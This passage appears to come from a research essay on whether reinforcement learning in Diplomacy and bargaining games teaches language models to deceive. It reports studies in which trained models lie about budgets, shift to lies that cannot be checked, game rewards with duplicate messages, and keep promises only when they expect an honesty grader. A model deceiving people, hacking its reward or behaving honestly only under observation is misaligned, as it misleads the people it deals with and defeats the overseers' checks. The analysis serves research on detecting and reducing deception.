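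Claude may have picked up this idea from its instructions, which included "Increasing Deception" and "Decreasing Reliability" as sample hypothesis names and a worked example of an ally becoming more prone to betrayal. Another worked example, about a defiant tone and ultimatums, closely resembles a hypothesis Claude proposed. The summaries may still have contained real signs of deception, but the proposal is weaker evidence than it would be if the instructions had not included these examples.

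Volunteers who knew of the deception hypothesis picked the later of two excerpts only 25% of the time, compared with an average of 48% without a hypothesis. This is weak evidence that the later excerpts looked less deceptive, because the test used only five pairs of excerpts and the study's 277 answers work out to roughly eight per hypothesis. If people were right 48% of the time, two or fewer correct answers out of eight would still occur in about 17% of such tests.

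Language-model judges tested a related hypothesis, about proposing pacts while secretly planning aggression against the same powers. The hypothesis raised their accuracy by 26.7 points, but the gain was far from significant ($p$ = 0.653). With the 50 pairs of excerpts that the paper describes, a gain that large would give a $p$-value of about 0.1 at most. Either the judges saw far fewer pairs, or the published value was corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

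These tests measure whether a hint helps someone date a 250-token excerpt, not how often the model deceived anyone. A broken promise involves a message and a later order, which may not fit into the same excerpt. Deception could double from 2% to 4% of messages, and most excerpts would still look the same. It could also stay constant while the model's style changed. Yan and colleagues did not compare promises with orders at successive updates, so their results neither show a rise in deception nor rule one out.

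Some of the habits that seemed to grow during training are aggressive but not dishonest. A player who issues an ultimatum or announces an attack warns the victim. The summaries that suggested growing deception also suggested that France increasingly refused German proposals for a demilitarised zone, which is the opposite of offering one to disguise an attack.

Other examples are harder to interpret. In one diary entry that Yan and colleagues use to illustrate manipulation, France records an alliance with England against Germany and, in the same turn, a demilitarised zone with Germany over Burgundy. This looks like double-dealing, but France might have kept out of Burgundy and attacked somewhere else, or not attacked at all.

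### Did lying pay in the training games?

The reward in these runs depended on supply centres, messages and technical errors, but not on whether promises were kept. A false promise earned the same 0.02 as a sincere one. Suppose that in a few of the 16 games in a group, France promises Germany that it will stay out of Burgundy, moves in anyway and later takes Munich. Those games will tend to have above-average rewards, and GRPO then makes everything France wrote in them more probable, including the false promise.

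The games ended early, around the spring of 1904, which made late betrayals especially low-risk. If France betrays a neighbour in the fall of 1903, the neighbour has no chance to take a centre in revenge, and a centre captured then is still worth 1.6 points to France.

The opponents also had no memory of earlier games, so France could not get a bad reputation. The training had no penalty for departing from the original model, so nothing in it preserved whatever honesty the model had at the start.

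However, the reward indirectly penalises an early betrayal if the victim fights back. Taking a centre in the fall of 1901 is worth 2.8 points. If France then loses one centre in 1902 and another in 1903 to the victim's revenge, it loses 2.2 and 1.6 points, 3.8 in all, and would have done better to keep its word. If it loses only the first of these centres, it still gains 0.6 points from the betrayal. France also needs other powers' support to take well-defended provinces, and a player who has just lied may not get it. Training could therefore teach a model to put off betrayals until the last years of the game.

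Whether training makes a model less honest depends largely on how its opponents treat promises. Lying helps a model against an opponent that believes every promise, but hurts it against one that remembers broken promises. If an opponent ignores promises altogether, lying makes no difference. The company's model learned whatever worked against Grok-4-fast, which may be more or less trusting than people.

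*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) gives some idea of how punishment affects untrained models. Grok never deceived others when punishment was visible to all, but did so 4.3% of the time when punishment was anonymous. A Qwen model deceived others about 21% of the time in both conditions. The full-press Diplomacy runs also used Grok, as the opponents, and Qwen, as the model being trained, though the versions may differ from those in the 2026 paper. Reinforcement learning could still teach Qwen to avoid punishment, because punishment would lower its reward.

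Deception also doesn't always work. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), GPT-5's messages were more deceptive when it was allowed to deceive, but it didn't win more often. If lies don't raise the reward, reinforcement learning shouldn't favour them.

A run of 25 updates may also be too short to teach skilful manipulation. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for winning hidden-role games in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, and the results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. The models learned to sway other players' votes when the reward measured that directly. Rewards for supply centres give more frequent feedback than a single win or loss, but they don't show which message changed a rival's mind.

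### Models trained to bargain

The closest controlled test is *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over everyday goods and measured its honesty before and after. The buyer had a highest acceptable price and the seller a lowest. In each round, both named a price and wrote a message at the same time, and they had a deal once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The model's reward was its share of the gap between the two limits, or nothing if there was no deal. The reward had no term for honesty or deception.

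A separate language model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant lying, 1 meant being misleading but technically truthful, 2 meant withholding information, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against one's own interest. The team trained either the buyer or the seller while the other stayed fixed. They used GRPO and CISPO, a variant that limits the size of updates differently. The table shows results for the situation each model trained in, where it knew both limits and the opponent knew only its own limit.

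| Trained side and method | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the gap | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 45% | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 46% | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 35% | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 47% | −0.72 |

All four became better at getting a good price and less honest. The CISPO seller pushed prices so high that buyers who made a deal paid more than their own limit on average, but it closed fewer deals than before. GPT-5.2 and a second judge both rated honesty lower after training at all four price levels tested. Honesty fell even though the training included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, so a similarly weak penalty would probably not have protected honesty in Diplomacy either.

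The buyer's gain depended on its messages. In one comparison, its price advantage fell from 22% of the gap to 1% when the team removed the messages and kept only the offers. The seller's gain depended more on aggressive offers, so its low honesty scores may partly reflect the judge's reaction to those offers. In some tests, the untrained seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 when it faced a trained buyer, so small changes in these scores don't necessarily come from the trained model's behaviour.

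*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger Qwen model with 30 billion weights as a buyer. It haggled with a fixed copy of the original model over 802 products listed on Amazon. The reward was again the buyer's share of the gap, with a penalty for offering more than its budget. Each update used 512 negotiations.

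The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and many negotiations then ended without a deal. It made higher offers for a while. From about the 30th update, it lowered them again but kept the seller negotiating and reached a deal about 90% of the time. Its average reward on new products rose from 0.01 to 0.77. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 0.40 without this training.

Liu and colleagues did not measure honesty, but they published two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, one from before training and one from after. The buyer's budget was $56 in both. The untrained buyer offered $50, then truthfully revealed its limit and paid the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and later offered $30, lying to the seller with the words "I can go no higher." It had just noted in its private reasoning that $35 would be within its budget.

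This is only one example, and the untrained model could bluff too. In the same conversation, the seller said it couldn't go below $30, although the cologne had cost it $23.24. The buyer could have improved its result without lying, by keeping its budget secret and making low offers. But the reward did not distinguish between hard bargaining and lying, so it gave the model no incentive to avoid lying.

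These experiments make it plausible that rewarding results alone would make a Diplomacy model less honest, but their setting differs from Diplomacy in two important ways. The seller never learns the buyer's real budget, so a lie about it is never exposed, whereas a Diplomacy player's promise about this turn's orders is tested as soon as the players reveal their orders. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also did not study repeated negotiations, in which a liar might lose future deals, while a Diplomacy player depends on the same six people for the whole game.

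### Lies that are harder to check

After the imitation stage, He and colleagues continued training their model in the hidden-role games, using reinforcement learning with a reward for winning. These games are closer to Diplomacy because multiple players talk over several rounds and can check some claims against the game's record. The reinforcement learning changed the kind of lies the model told when it had to conceal its role.

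| Hidden players | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches stating a known falsehood | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Speeches accusing someone they know is innocent | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Games won against the training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Games won against a new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

The model made fewer false statements that others could disprove and more false accusations that they could not. Such an accusation is also a lie if the accuser states it as fact, because the accuser knows the victim is innocent. The shift carried over to AI-LieDar, where outright falsification fell from 47% to 31% of conversations after 240 updates, while partial lies, such as evasion and concealment, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers did not clearly change. Another language model identified the statements in the games and no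 human checked the results, but the changes are large and fairly steady.

In Diplomacy, a similar shift would mean fewer broken promises and more false rumours. If France promises to stay out of Burgundy and then enters it, Germany finds out the same turn. But if France tells Germany that England is planning an attack and none comes, Germany may not be able to tell whether France lied or England changed its mind. A count of broken commitments could therefore fall while the model deceived people more.

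The last two rows of the table are relevant to whether such habits would work against people. After 180 updates, the hidden players won far more games against the opponent they had trained with, but no more than before against a new one. The side that had to find them improved against both. A Diplomacy model that trains only against Grok might therefore learn to tell lies that Grok believes but people see through, which would limit its success without making it honest.

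### Attempts to train for honesty

No published Diplomacy run has rewarded a model for kept promises or penalised it for broken ones. The closest is Cicero's training, which based each message on planned orders and used a filter for likely lies, but the designers did not report how often Cicero would have lied without these measures.

Outside Diplomacy, the results are mixed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested several kinds of training on a model that deceived others 51% of the time when it had an incentive to. Fine-tuning for honesty reduced this to 40%, the only clear change among the methods tested. Training for business success raised the rate by at most 8 points, which was not a clear increase. This is some evidence that commercial rewards don't always make models less honest, though the training may have been too small to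 show an effect.

One kind of fine-tuning in that study, which used conversations that a judge had graded for deception, raised the share of lies that succeeded in a control condition from 41% to about 76%. This happened whether the training aimed at business success or at honesty. A model trained this way might lie less often but be believed more often when it did.

Researchers can also make honesty part of the reward. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, Liao and colleagues (2022) added a falsehood detector and a reward term to a small bargaining model to discourage lying. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations to make models less deceptive. It uses several measures of deception, including the number of falsehoods and how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth. The latter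 measure would suit Diplomacy, where a player can mislead others with true statements.

Training can penalise only the lies that are detected. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes how the model that assigns rewards may fail to recognise a subtle omission or a plausible excuse as deception, even when it sees everything, including the agent's private reasoning. It may then give the deception a high reward, which creates pressure towards more advanced deception.

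If training penalised only the lies that the available Diplomacy detectors catch, a model could avoid the penalty by telling other kinds. The classifier that Wongkamjan and colleagues built to spot offers that are too good to be true caught 19 of 80 lies, and most of the lies it missed contained no specific orders. He and colleagues found the same shift from checkable to uncheckable lies even without a penalty.

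A model may also learn to be honest only when it expects someone to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested a late training checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 family on tasks that tempted it to break an explicit promise. It broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the opposite. This dependence on the grader had grown since an earlier checkpoint. A Diplomacy model trained with an honesty reward could likewise keep its promises in the training games and break them in games where it saw no sign of a grader.

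Rewarding kept promises directly would create another loophole. Good Start Labs' model learned to send duplicate messages because each one earned a small reward. With a similar reward for every kept promise, a model could promise Turkey each turn that the French army in Paris will not attack Constantinople, which that army cannot reach in one move. A model could avoid a penalty for broken promises by promising nothing, much as Cicero often went silent before a move that the other player would dislike.
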